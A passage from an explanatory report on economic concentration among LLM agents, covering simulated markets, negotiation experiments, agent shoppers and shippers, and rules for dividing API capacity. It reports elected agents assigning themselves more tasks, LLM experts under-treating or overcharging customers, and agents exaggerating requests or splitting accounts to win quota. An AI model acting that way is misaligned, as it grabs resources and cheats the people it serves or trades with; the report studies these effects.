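Another kind of concentration appears when people copy whatever makes money. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports on populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay over 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an LLM receives before a task.

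Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. Its replacement got 1,000 units and a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

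At first, agents in the token market wrote about 309 tokens per question, which cost them more than three times what they earned. Agents instructed to answer silently lasted longer, so later agents inherited those instructions. By the last round, token use had halved and the share of correct answers had fallen from 37% to 10%. In the accuracy market, that share rose from 37% to 94%.

Pilgrim and colleagues traced every agent in the final round back to one of the 20 founders. They also ran a neutral version without payments, in which two random agents left each round and the replacements copied random survivors:

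| Market | Average share of the leading founder's descendants | Founders with surviving descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 93% | 1.3 |
| Accuracy | 47% | 5.1 |
| Neutral | 32% | 6.7 |

In the neutral version, random copying alone raised the leading founder's share from 5% to 32%. In the token market, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs. Turnover was almost the same in both, about two agents per round, so the leading founder's much higher share in the token market came from copying the profitable agents.

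This is a clear case of concentration without power-seeking. The agents did not know the market existed, so they could not have planned to take it over. Nobody told them about the payments or the possibility of bankruptcy, they got no feedback on their answers, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

But the experiment showed concentration in agent designs rather than wealth, since the agents didn't trade or take customers from each other and each newcomer received its own funds. If 20 firms copied the same successful instructions, their wealth could remain evenly spread, but their agents could all make the same mistakes. One firm would have the whole market if it owned the successful design and ran all the copies itself.

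### Whether stronger models win better terms

Stronger models usually get better prices in negotiations. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over 50 products, from electronics to houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and only the seller knew the wholesale price. As a buyer, o3 got the largest discounts, and as a seller it gave very small ones. GPT-3.5 was the weakest model overall. The researchers also compared six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones got better deals in both roles.

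The seller's choice of model mattered much more than the buyer's. Against a seller using GPT-3.5, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points, or about $500 on a $20,000 car. Against a buyer using GPT-3.5, changing the seller's model shifted the average discount by up to 14.9 points, or about $3,000 on the same car. If this pattern holds in real markets, merchants have more to gain from a better agent than shoppers do.

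Hard bargaining can secure a good price but reduce total profit by losing deals. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per completed sale but completed too few sales to earn the most. The strongest bargainer, o3, also closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 had the highest total profit, about 13 times that of GPT-3.5.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measured how five models split the gains from trade, the difference between an item's value to the buyer and its value to the seller. As a seller, o3 got 77% of the gains on average, compared with 50% for the weakest seller. As a buyer, it got 47%, compared with 24% for the weakest buyer. Sellers had a built-in advantage because they moved first, so an agent's role mattered about as much as its model.

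According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a more capable model gets more of the gains than a weaker one from the same family, whichever role it plays, but this does not hold consistently across providers. An agent's patience, or how little it loses from a delay, matters more than its capability. The agents agreed in at least 98% of cases, but they took about three rounds where ideal negotiators would need one or two, and the delay used up much of the value of their deals. A principal with plenty of cash can usually wait longer, so some of the advantage in bargaining may come directly from wealth rather than from buying a better model.

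Knowing more than the other side also helps less in negotiation than in a betting pool. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what their negotiating partners valued. The agents understood this information and referred to it in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. They often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for something valuable in return. Opening offers strongly influenced the final agreement, more than the two sides' preferences did. Qian's agents could profit from information just by betting on what they believed, whereas a negotiator has to work out how to use it.

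Specialised software may do better than any LLM that principals can cheaply run themselves. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) matched nine language models against negotiating programs that were not LLMs. Against the two strongest programs, one based on optimisation and one on machine learning, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The result might not hold for the best models of late 2026, which are far ahead of tested models such as Llama 3.3 and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Still, it suggests that a small firm with a good specialised program could compete with a richer one that pays for a general-purpose model.

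The best evidence from trades in real goods is Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude Opus 4.5 got better prices than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as both seller and buyer. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the results. The price estimates are somewhat uncertain because the agents chose their own trading partners, and Opus may have been better at finding promising deals.

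In the market whose deals Anthropic carried out, each participant sold an average of 2.7 items and bought as many. At that rate, Opus's better prices would be worth about $14 per person over the week, or 14% of the starting budget. Winners in the negotiation experiments could not use their gains to trade on a larger scale, so the experiments show unequal results but not growing inequality.

### How the rules change the outcome

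The rules can create inequality even among agents that start out identical. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, gave six copies of a model 38 units of energy each and ran them together for up to 25 days. Each agent lost 3 units per day and a little more each time it called the model. It could gain energy by solving cybersecurity tasks, but there were only three tasks per day. An agent that reached zero was permanently eliminated.

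The agents held elections in all 12 main runs. In half, the winner decided who got the tasks, and in the other half the software assigned tasks at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality as the average of two Gini coefficients, one for access to tasks and one for energy. This average was 0.085 higher when the elected agent controlled the tasks. Most of the difference was in energy, where the Gini was 0.149 higher, compared with 0.020 for access.

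Elected agents gave themselves more tasks, which is close to power-seeking, although nobody had told them to seek office. They also left fewer tasks unassigned, and the longest periods an agent went without work became shorter. The inequality measure counted dead agents as having zero energy, so part of the measured inequality may reflect deaths rather than any agent accumulating energy.

This table compares the main experiments by the rules that the mathematical models identify as important:

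| Experiment | Wealth carries over | Ruin is final | Newcomers enter | Main difference between agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian, unequal sensors | Yes | Yes | No | Information | Best-informed agent gets at least 99.9% |
| Qian, twin agents | Yes | Yes | No | None between the twins | Unequal in two of four valid runs |
| Market-Bench | Yes | Yes | No | Model | Gini rises from 0.07 to 0.21 |
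| Town economy | Yes | No exits | No | Starting wealth | Gini falls from 0.67 to 0.64 |
| Evolution, token market | Yes | Yes | Yes, as copies | Instructions | One founder's descendants reach 93% |
| Zhang and Shang | Yes | Yes | No | None at the start | More inequality if one agent assigns work |
| Project Deal | No | No | No | Model | Better prices for the stronger model |

Wealth carried over in all but one of these experiments, yet the results range from near-monopoly to a slight decline in inequality. The share of their wealth that agents risked matters more than whether it carried over. Qian's agents bet everything they had in every round, whereas the town's agents mostly left their money in the bank. In Market-Bench, limited stock and customer demand also restricted what a rich shop could do with its money.

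Bankruptcy makes differences in resources permanent when bankrupt agents cannot return to the market, but how often it happens depends partly on the agents. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five LLM firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days, and price wars drove some of them bankrupt. The bankruptcy rate varied between models under the same rules. It fell to between 13% and 20% when three of the five firms had extra software meant to keep prices sustainable and each customer saw only one firm.

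Gifts can also delay ruin. Zhang and Shang's agents sometimes gave energy to others that had too little to cover the next day's charge, and in 32 of 34 cases the gift made up the shortfall. When the researchers changed the rules so that running out of energy had no consequences, almost all transfers stopped.

Newcomers can reduce the winners' profits, but they don't necessarily make a market less concentrated. In the evolution experiment, they copied the winners, which made the market more uniform. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system in which LLM agents bid for the right to work on part of a problem, bankrupt agents leave and new ones keep arriving. It gives a proof that, under stable conditions, agents that bid more than the work is worth to them eventually go bankrupt, while those that bid less can accumulate wealth. Competition then pushes the winning bids up towards the value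 of the work, which leaves the winner less to accumulate.

Identical agents may stay equal if they make the same decisions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gave ten LLM agents $100 each to bet on 50 questions, with winnings carried over between questions. Their errors were strongly correlated, so on many questions nearly all the agents were right or nearly all were wrong. They traded with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula, so they could all gain or lose together. If the agents had bet only against each other, as Qian's did, shared mistakes would not have changed their relative wealth, and the few questions on which they disagreed would have determined which agents got rich.

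## Experiments with LLM agents as buyers

LLM agents that all make the same decisions may stay equal to one another while making the sellers they buy from very unequal. If most agents prefer the same shop, it gets most of the orders on its first day, before it has any reviews or regular customers. In one experiment, up to three quarters of the agents chose the same seller on the first day. Whether this concentration lasts depends mainly on the market's rules, especially whether the preferred seller can run out of capacity.

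### Why shared preferences concentrate sales

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same or similar models, can leave people worse off because they all make the same mistakes. This can happen even if the shared algorithm is better than every alternative each of them has. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) recount this result in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*.

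Suppose a fraction *c* of buyers share one favourite among *n* sellers, and the remaining buyers spread evenly over all of them. The HHI is then

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000\left[c^2 + \frac{1-c^2}{n}\right]$$

With 20 sellers, the HHI is 500 if no buyers share a favourite, 2,875 if half of them do, and 5,844 if three quarters do. These values do not depend on time. The favourite leads from the start, whereas in preferential attachment a seller's lead grows from its earlier sales.

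Human buyers differ in income, taste and experience, so they buy different things. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives two reasons to expect less variety from agents. LLMs tend to reproduce the average pattern in their training data, and the leading models learn from largely the same data with similar methods. Using a mix of models, more randomness in their answers and detailed user profiles could restore some variety. The paper is conceptual, so it does not measure how strong these effects are.

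### A freight market with 50 LLM shippers

Ezaki and colleagues simulated a market in which 50 agents, acting for companies with goods to ship, chose among 20 trucking firms (carriers) every day for 30 days. Most runs used OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, and others used Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents were divided into five groups of ten. Four groups were each instructed to prioritise a different factor (cost, reliability, capacity or specialisation), and the fifth was instructed to weigh all factors evenly.

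Each shipper had one load a day and ranked three carriers. The load went to the first of the three with enough space left, and if all three were full, it stayed behind. Carriers changed their prices daily according to demand:

$$p_{\text{next}} = p\,[\,1 + 0.1\,(\pi - 1)\,]$$

Here π is the weight of the loads that shippers offered the carrier that day, divided by its daily capacity. A carrier offered three times its capacity therefore raised its price by 20%, up to a cap of 1.5. After each delivery, the shipper left a review that was positive with a probability equal to the carrier's true reliability. Some carriers started with more than 100 reviews, and others with none.

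On the first day, one carrier received up to 38 of the 50 first choices, or 76%. It was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability. When the researchers kept the same 20 carriers and changed only the shippers' model, agents from all three companies chose this carrier most often. With other sets of carriers, the agents favoured a different one, sometimes with as little as 28% of first choices.

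The favourite could not serve all this demand. The largest carriers could haul 70 tons a day, or about four average loads, so most shippers had to use their second or third choice. The favourite's price also rose. In one run it reached the cap within 13 days, and the carrier's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Across the first five runs, the top-3 share of first choices fell from an average of 79% on day one to 42% at the end of the month. Random choice would have produced about 18%.

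Newcomers also got work. In many human markets, sellers without reviews struggle to win the customers who could review them, but here shippers turned to unknown carriers when established ones were full or expensive. One carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 started with four reviews and a rating of only 0.25. It carried 81 loads during the month and finished with a rating of 0.84.

Capacity limits caused most of the shift away from the favourite, while prices determined how fast it happened. When prices adjusted only a fifth as fast as normal, the favourite still had 41% of first choices on day two, compared with 23% at the normal rate. By day 30, its share was between 15% and 17% at every rate tested.

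This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 over the month and halved shipper surplus, the value of the deliveries to shippers minus what they paid.

These figures measure how concentrated the requests were, not how concentrated the business was. Even the largest carrier could haul only about 9% of an average day's freight, so no firm could have taken over the market, although a popular one could charge more per load. A seller of software or digital subscriptions has no such limit. If 76% of agents preferred its product on the first day, it could serve them all and still have capacity for later buyers.

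### What reduced concentration in the freight market

The marketplace could change how many carriers each shipper saw. With GPT agents, the final top-3 share was between 26% and 31% when each shipper saw up to ten randomly drawn carriers. It rose to 40% with 15 carriers and 43% with all 20. With Gemini it reached 51%, but with Claude it stayed between 25% and 31% however many carriers each shipper saw.

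The favourite carrier's overall share was about 9% when agents saw lists of three and 14% when they saw the full list of 20. The agents chose it 57% of the time when it appeared on a short list, but any given carrier appeared on only 15% of those lists. Short lists limit concentration because most buyers don't see the favourite, but they may also hide the best option from a buyer who needs it.

The researchers also tried four other changes, each with all 20 carriers on the list:

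| Change | Final top-3 share of first choices | Clear difference from the standard market? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | |
| Show each carrier's remaining capacity | 29% | Yes |
| Split shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini | 41% | No |
| Keep the list in a fixed order | about 42% | No |
| Show each carrier's recent popularity | about 44% | No |

(The 46% is an average over ten runs, including the five that averaged about 42%.)

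Showing remaining capacity worked because it kept shippers from crowding onto the same carrier. The marketplace processed shippers one after another and updated the figures as trucks filled, so later agents could see that the favourite was full and put another carrier first. The HHI of first-day requests was about 1,100, compared with 3,100 without this information. Prices rose less, and almost no loads were left behind. Shipper surplus more than doubled, from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit of freight. The combined surplus of shippers and carriers also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76, so only part of the shippers' gain came from carriers.

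Mixing models had little effect because all three most often chose the same seller. The mixed market's top-3 share of 41% is close to the average of the shares the three models produced separately, so mixing seems to have averaged the models' tendencies without adding diversity. If every shipper had used Claude, concentration would have fallen about as much as it did when capacity was shown, but each company chooses its model for its own reasons.

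Shuffling the list did not clearly reduce concentration either. The standard market shuffled it for every decision, but concentration was no higher when the researchers kept the order fixed. With only five runs for each change, though, they could have missed a modest effect of order, popularity or mixing.

Giving agents different instructions spread demand more visibly. In the last days of one standard run, shippers told to minimise cost paid an average of 0.50, while those told to put reliability first paid 1.48 and used different carriers. Each group favoured a few carriers. This supports the idea that user profiles can diversify demand, at least when users want clearly different things.

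All 50 agents had the same prompt apart from their priorities, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day agreement as a worst case. Real companies would write their own instructions and have different contracts and software. Results can be even worse under complete uniformity. When all 50 shippers used a program that ranked carriers by one fixed formula and saw the full list, they competed for the same few carriers, and only 23% of loads were delivered.

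### Shared preferences compared with copying

Human buyers can also concentrate sales by copying one another. In the 2006 MusicLab experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let some participants in an online music market see which songs others had chosen. This made the songs' success more unequal and, above all, less predictable, because early choices influenced later ones.

In the freight market, models from three companies picked the same carrier before there were any earlier choices to copy, which made the early winner predictable. A seller facing LLM buyers could therefore test its offer on those models before launch, whereas testing songs on a few listeners would not reveal which one the crowd would later copy. Hiding sales figures can reduce copying, but it does not change preferences that buyers already share.

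Later results in the freight market varied more. The final top-3 share ranged from about a third to about two thirds across runs, and showing carriers' true reliability instead of their ratings did not narrow the range. Reliability did not affect deliveries in this simulation, so the agents had little to gain from better information about it. About three quarters of the variation in top-3 share came from differences in the carriers and loads that the researchers had drawn, although it looks like the unpredictability in MusicLab. To measure the role of early luck, they would need to run the market many times with the same carriers and loads.

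### What shopping agents choose

Shopping agents built on different models don't always choose the same product. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight real Amazon products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick one for a typical person, and shuffled the products between trials.

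Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. An even split among the products would have given it 12.5%. The agents never bought some brands of stapler. Purchases would probably be less concentrated with real customers, who often have a budget or a favourite brand. The results are more relevant when people give their agent no guidance beyond a request such as "buy some staplers."

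The models may have agreed more in the freight market because carriers differed mainly in a few numbers, whereas the shop also had brands, descriptions and a page layout.

All three models favoured products in the top row, but they preferred different columns. Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the page with a text list removed the effect. A shop that always puts the same products in the top row could therefore concentrate agents' purchases on them.

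A badge reading "Overall Pick" had an even larger effect with some models. It raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered the chance to 8–9%.

The results can also be used to estimate whether reviews would lock in an early leader. Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard choice model in which a product's odds of being chosen depend on its number of reviews raised to a power. If reviews accumulate in proportion to sales, this power corresponds to *g* in the Pólya urn. It was 0.42 for Claude, 0.50 for Gemini and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. All three are below 1, so reviews alone would not make a lucky early lead permanent.

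They would still magnify real differences between products. Suppose agents are *a* times as likely to choose one product as another when both have the same number of reviews. In the long run, the ratio of their sales, *R*, must reproduce itself:

$$R = a\,R^{\,g} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = a^{1/(1-g)}$$

If *a* is 2, the better product ends up selling about 3 times as much as the other when Claude is the buyer, 4 times as much with Gemini and 14 times as much with GPT-4.1. A shop that also gave its bestsellers the top row or a badge would strengthen the feedback, perhaps enough to push *g* above 1 and create lasting monopolies. The experiment randomized rankings and badges, so it does not show how likely this is.

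Sellers can also try to influence agents. The researchers had another AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In three quarters of cases, the product's share did not change significantly, but one mouse pad gained almost 22 percentage points with GPT-4.1. Only one seller at a time had this help, and the gains might largely cancel out if all sellers used it.

A leading product can also lose its position when the AI model making the purchases is updated. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. With the same products on offer, one Fitbit watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share, and the most popular office lamp and toilet paper changed. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the release favoured those in the top row. Each version may concentrate sales, but sellers can't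 rely on keeping a lead if updates keep changing which products sell best.

### Agents that accept the first offer

Speed can matter more than quality when agents negotiate with several businesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and accepted offers. The customers' agents took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely took the third. The first offer's advantage was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

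This bias concentrates sales only if the same business keeps answering first. If three businesses are equally fast, each will be first about a third of the time, and their sales will even out. If one is always a second faster, it could get nearly all the orders. Richer businesses can pay for faster responses, so the bias also favours them.

Accepting the first offer hurts the customer only when better offers arrive later. The agents performed worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When their search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 4% with GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more poor matches and then accept their early offers.

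A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together. This might work reasonably well, because the leading models in the same study chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their position in the search results. However, a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the one listed third more than half the time.

### Whether newer and more capable models choose more alike

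There is little evidence on newer models. The freight experiment suggests that list order may matter less than it did in the 2025 shop. If gpt-5.4-mini had strongly preferred carriers at the top of the list, fixing the order should have sent more requests to the same carriers, and it did not clearly do so. But the carriers' prices and capacity could have hidden such a preference.

Agents still respond to marketing. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how much more a seller could charge an LLM shopper by adding a particular marketing cue. Some cues worked and others did not. The pattern differed from that of human shoppers but was partly the same across models. Such shared weaknesses would let one sales trick attract many agents at once. Neither study tested whether newer agents still accept the first offer.

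More capable models may also trade more alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied recent price movements, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's value and its price. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by that gap, then compared what was left across models. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

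They use a formula for the variance of the average of *N* models to show why this matters:

$$\text{Var} = \sigma^2\left[\frac{1-\rho}{N} + \rho\right]$$

Here σ² is the variance for one model and ρ is the average correlation between models. If the models were independent, their quirks would cancel out as *N* grew. In the experiment, adding more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model.

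This is moderate evidence that capable models behave alike. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are not 21 independent observations. Some of the similarity may also be sensible, since good traders may react in the same way to price movements and analysts' opinions, and the researchers did not remove the models' responses to these. The agents were also trading a single asset rather than choosing among sellers. If the result carries over to shopping, better agents would concentrate sales more, and using several companies' models would help little, as in the freight market. Buyers could benefit if the agents agree on the best product, but could be worse off if the agents all believe the same misleading information.

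In Ross and colleagues' market simulation, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as LLM traders replaced random ones. But when every agent read commentary that falsely called the asset overvalued, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

### More concentration at lower prices

Buyers can gain from a concentrated market if they all choose the cheapest seller. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets for expert services such as repairs, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Four experts and four customers, all using GPT-5.1, interacted for 16 rounds. An expert could cheat by selling a cheap treatment that did not solve a serious problem, or by charging for an expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

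The researchers compared the results with a 2011 experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The table shows LLM agents that had no stated goal. In some markets, customers could verify which treatment they received, or recognise an expert they had used before:

| Customers can verify the treatment | Customers can recognise experts | Participants | Customers per active expert | Average price | Serious problems under-treated | Customer profit per round |
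|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Humans | 1.5 | 5.35 | 73% | 1.21 |
| No | No | LLMs | 3.0 | 4.66 | 100% | 1.61 |
| No | Yes | Humans | 1.5 | 5.80 | 64% | 0.94 |
| No | Yes | LLMs | 3.1 | 4.63 | 87% | 2.87 |
| Yes | No | Humans | 1.6 | 5.19 | 53% | 2.18 |
| Yes | No | LLMs | 3.4 | 2.70 | 100% | 1.33 |
| Yes | Yes | Humans | 1.6 | 5.58 | 36% | 2.59 |
| Yes | Yes | LLMs | 2.6 | 2.89 | 99% | 2.91 |

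An active LLM expert served about twice as many customers as a human one, and in some markets it handled almost all the trade in a round. LLM customers looked mainly at price, so they tended to pick the same expert. Their focus on price pushed prices down, but it also made the customers easy to cheat, because they did not consider whether an expert's prices gave it a reason to be dishonest. They still earned more than human customers in three of the four types of market. In the fourth, they earned less than the 1.6 they would have received for staying out.

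The researchers also tried experts with other goals. Experts that cared only about fairness rarely under-treated anyone. Their customers earned between 4.0 and 5.6 per round, although trade was about as concentrated as before or more so. In these markets, the experts' honesty mattered more to customers than how many experts shared the trade.

The figures describe single rounds, so they don't show whether the same expert led throughout. The experts also could not go out of business, which rules out the price rises that can follow a rival's exit.

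## Competition for computing power and API quotas

An LLM agent can earn money only while it can run, so how computing power is divided may affect which agents get rich. When researchers have let agents share a fixed capacity, the usual result has been overload or waste, which harms the whole group, rather than concentration. Concentration depends more on the rules for who gets served when capacity runs short.

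### Why agents need quotas

An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another over a network, and an LLM agent typically calls a model through one at every step of its work. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents need far more tokens than ordinary model calls do, because each cycle of reasoning, tool use and self-correction consumes tokens.

A rate limit is a quota over a short period, such as a maximum number of requests or tokens per minute. The scheduling tool in *HiveMind* (2026) defaults to 50 requests and 80,000 tokens per minute for Anthropic's models, though an account's real limits may differ. Under those settings, an agent that uses 1,000 tokens per step can take 50 steps a minute, but one that uses 20,000 can take only four. If two agents spot the same underpriced item and one has run out of quota, the other gets the item. Quotas matter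 less for work without rivals or deadlines.

Platforms also limit how many agent sessions an account can run at once. Some reserve a separate computing environment for each session and hold it even while the agent waits for a model's reply. The agents tested in *Held While Waiting* (2026) tied up tens to hundreds of environments for each processor core they kept busy. A firm can therefore hit its session limit while its processors are almost idle. The limit covers the whole account, so a firm's agents also compete with its other software.

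Principals with enough money can avoid much of this competition. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) distinguishes several tiers of service. Customers on the standard tier share capacity, and their service slows when demand rises. Azure and Google also sell reserved capacity with guaranteed throughput, and companies such as Together AI and Nebius offer processors that serve only one customer.

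### Quotas that grow with past spending

Providers can also raise an account's limits as the account spends more or gets older. This may create cumulative advantage, depending on how the limits are set.

Suppose an account can spend $100 a month on API calls until its total spending reaches $1,000, and $1,000 a month after that. Two agents each earn $1.20 for every dollar of calls and always use their full quota, but one starts five months before the other. When the early starter reaches the higher limit, it has made $200 in profit and the latecomer $100. Five months later, when the latecomer reaches the higher limit too, the totals are $1,200 and $200, so the rule has increased the early starter's lead from twofold to sixfold.

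From then on both agents make $200 a month, and after ten more months the ratio falls to about 1.5. The lead shrinks because both agents have reached the highest limit. It could last if the early starter used its five good months to win customers who rarely switch, or if limits kept rising with spending. If a provider divided a fixed capacity in proportion to past use, early leads would last without growing, as in the Pólya urn when *g* is 1.

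A higher limit is also worthless to an agent that does not use up its current one, or that earns less from extra calls than they cost.

Account age is a fairer criterion in one respect, because a rich principal's account ages no faster than a poor one's. An age rule delays newcomers only for a fixed time. It also makes opening many new accounts a less effective way to get more quota, although someone who plans ahead can open them early.

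### Ways to divide scarce capacity

Suppose a provider has 100 units of capacity, and a small, a medium and a large agent request 20, 50 and 80 units. The requests total 150, so at least one agent must get less than it requested.

Max-min fairness makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. An equal split would give each agent 33.3 units, but the small agent needs only 20. The other two split the remaining 80 equally, so the allocation is 20, 40 and 40. The proportional rule gives every agent two thirds of its request, or 13.3, 33.3 and 53.3 units.

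Under the proportional rule, agents can gain by requesting more than they need. If the large agent requests 160 units instead of 80, it gets 69.6, and the small agent gets only 8.7. The small agent would have to request 32.5 units to get the 20 it needs, even if the other two requested only what they needed. If all three double their requests, the allocation stays the same, but the provider no longer knows how much capacity its customers need.

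Max-min fairness removes this incentive, because the large agent gets 40 units whether it asks for 80 or 800. But it can gain by splitting its request between two accounts that ask for 40 each. The provider then sees four customers, and the large agent gets 53.3 units in total while the medium one drops to 26.7. Splitting doesn't help under the proportional rule, because the two requests still add up to 80. A provider therefore has to consider whether its customers can more easily exaggerate their needs or open extra accounts.

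An auction makes it expensive for agents to exaggerate how much capacity they need, but it favours agents with more money. Suppose three agents have budgets of $10, $30 and $160, bid all of it, and split 100 units of capacity in proportion to their bids. The price is $2 per unit, and the agent with $160 gets its full demand of 80 units.

| Rule | Small agent | Medium agent | Large agent | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
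| Max-min fairness | 20 | 40 | 40 | 3,600 |
| Max-min, large agent uses two accounts | 20 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 3,956 |
| Proportional to requests | 13.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 4,133 |
| Proportional, large agent requests 160 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 69.6 | 5,388 |
| Auction with unequal budgets | 5 | 15 | 80 | 6,650 |

If every agent earns the same amount per unit of capacity, the three budgets stay in the same proportions, so the auction doesn't necessarily increase inequality.

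Real quotas are more complicated because requests and tokens can both be scarce. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026) points out that LLM providers cap both at once. One solution is dominant-resource fairness, which finds the resource each user takes the largest fraction of and equalises those fractions across users.

Suppose the limits are 100 requests and 100,000 tokens per minute, and one agent sends requests of 500 tokens while another sends requests of 4,000. Dominant-resource fairness gives the first agent about 67 requests per minute and the second about 17, so the first gets two thirds of the request limit and the second gets two thirds of the token limit. The dispatcher in the paper kept this kind of fairness near 0.99 when tokens were the scarcer resource, presumably on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. A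 firm can use such a tool to share its own quota among its agents, but it does not affect how the provider divides capacity between firms.

### Experiments in which agents overload a shared resource

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four LLM agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a shared resource. If the requests exceeded capacity, the system overloaded and no agent got anything. The agents could not communicate. They scored a point for requesting when there was room or holding back when there was not, and lost a point otherwise.

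With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models. Agents deciding by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson suggest that the models reason alike and so tend to make the same choice at the same time. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also requested too often. At least three agents must have made requests in every overloaded round, so average demand in the larger models' runs was at least 2.2 units, more than the capacity of two.

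The evidence that larger models are worse is weak because the runs also differed in the personalities the researchers gave the agents and in how much randomness they added to the agents' choices. Personality had a very large effect. With three agents and a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%.

The researchers also sorted all 154 agents from their 43 runs into three groups by behaviour. The table includes an estimate of how often each group was served, which is the share of rounds with a request minus the share in which that request met an overload:

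| Group | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Rounds served (estimate) | Average longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 11% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 38% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 2% | 74 rounds |

If every agent counts equally, the aggressive group made up 27% of agents but got about 65% of successful requests. Agents in different runs never competed, so this does not show that aggressive agents took the resource from the others. An agent that made many requests would be classed as aggressive in a run with little overload but as opportunistic in a crowded one.

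One set of runs with four large models is also hard to reconcile with the main result. In these runs, 19 of the 20 agents belonged to the aggressive group, whose requests met an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. That average would have to be at least 54% if the runs had overloaded 72.5% of the time, so the 21% and 72.5% figures may come from different runs.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested seven agents that ran on six very small models, including GPT-2. The models predicted the next round's demand from recent numbers, and a separate program turned the predictions into requests for capacity. When there was less than about half a unit of capacity per agent, overload was lowest if each agent decided whether to request capacity by an independent coin flip with the right odds. With more capacity, varied models that learned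 from experience did better than coin flips and almost eliminated overload.

Johnson writes that some individuals "profit handsomely" when the resource is scarcest. With a capacity of one, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents that followed their models' predictions won 84.2% of the time. Holding back during an overload also counted as a win, so an agent could win without getting the resource. At most 8.5% of rounds could have served anyone, so at least 90% of these agents' wins came from holding back. A real agent that needs computing power to work would lose money in those rounds.

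### Wasted capacity when everyone chooses the same server

Agents can also waste capacity by crowding onto one resource while another goes unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents with one job each chose between two servers. The larger server failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. In the main tests, nine jobs remained in the last round. The larger server could process six of them and the smaller server could process two.

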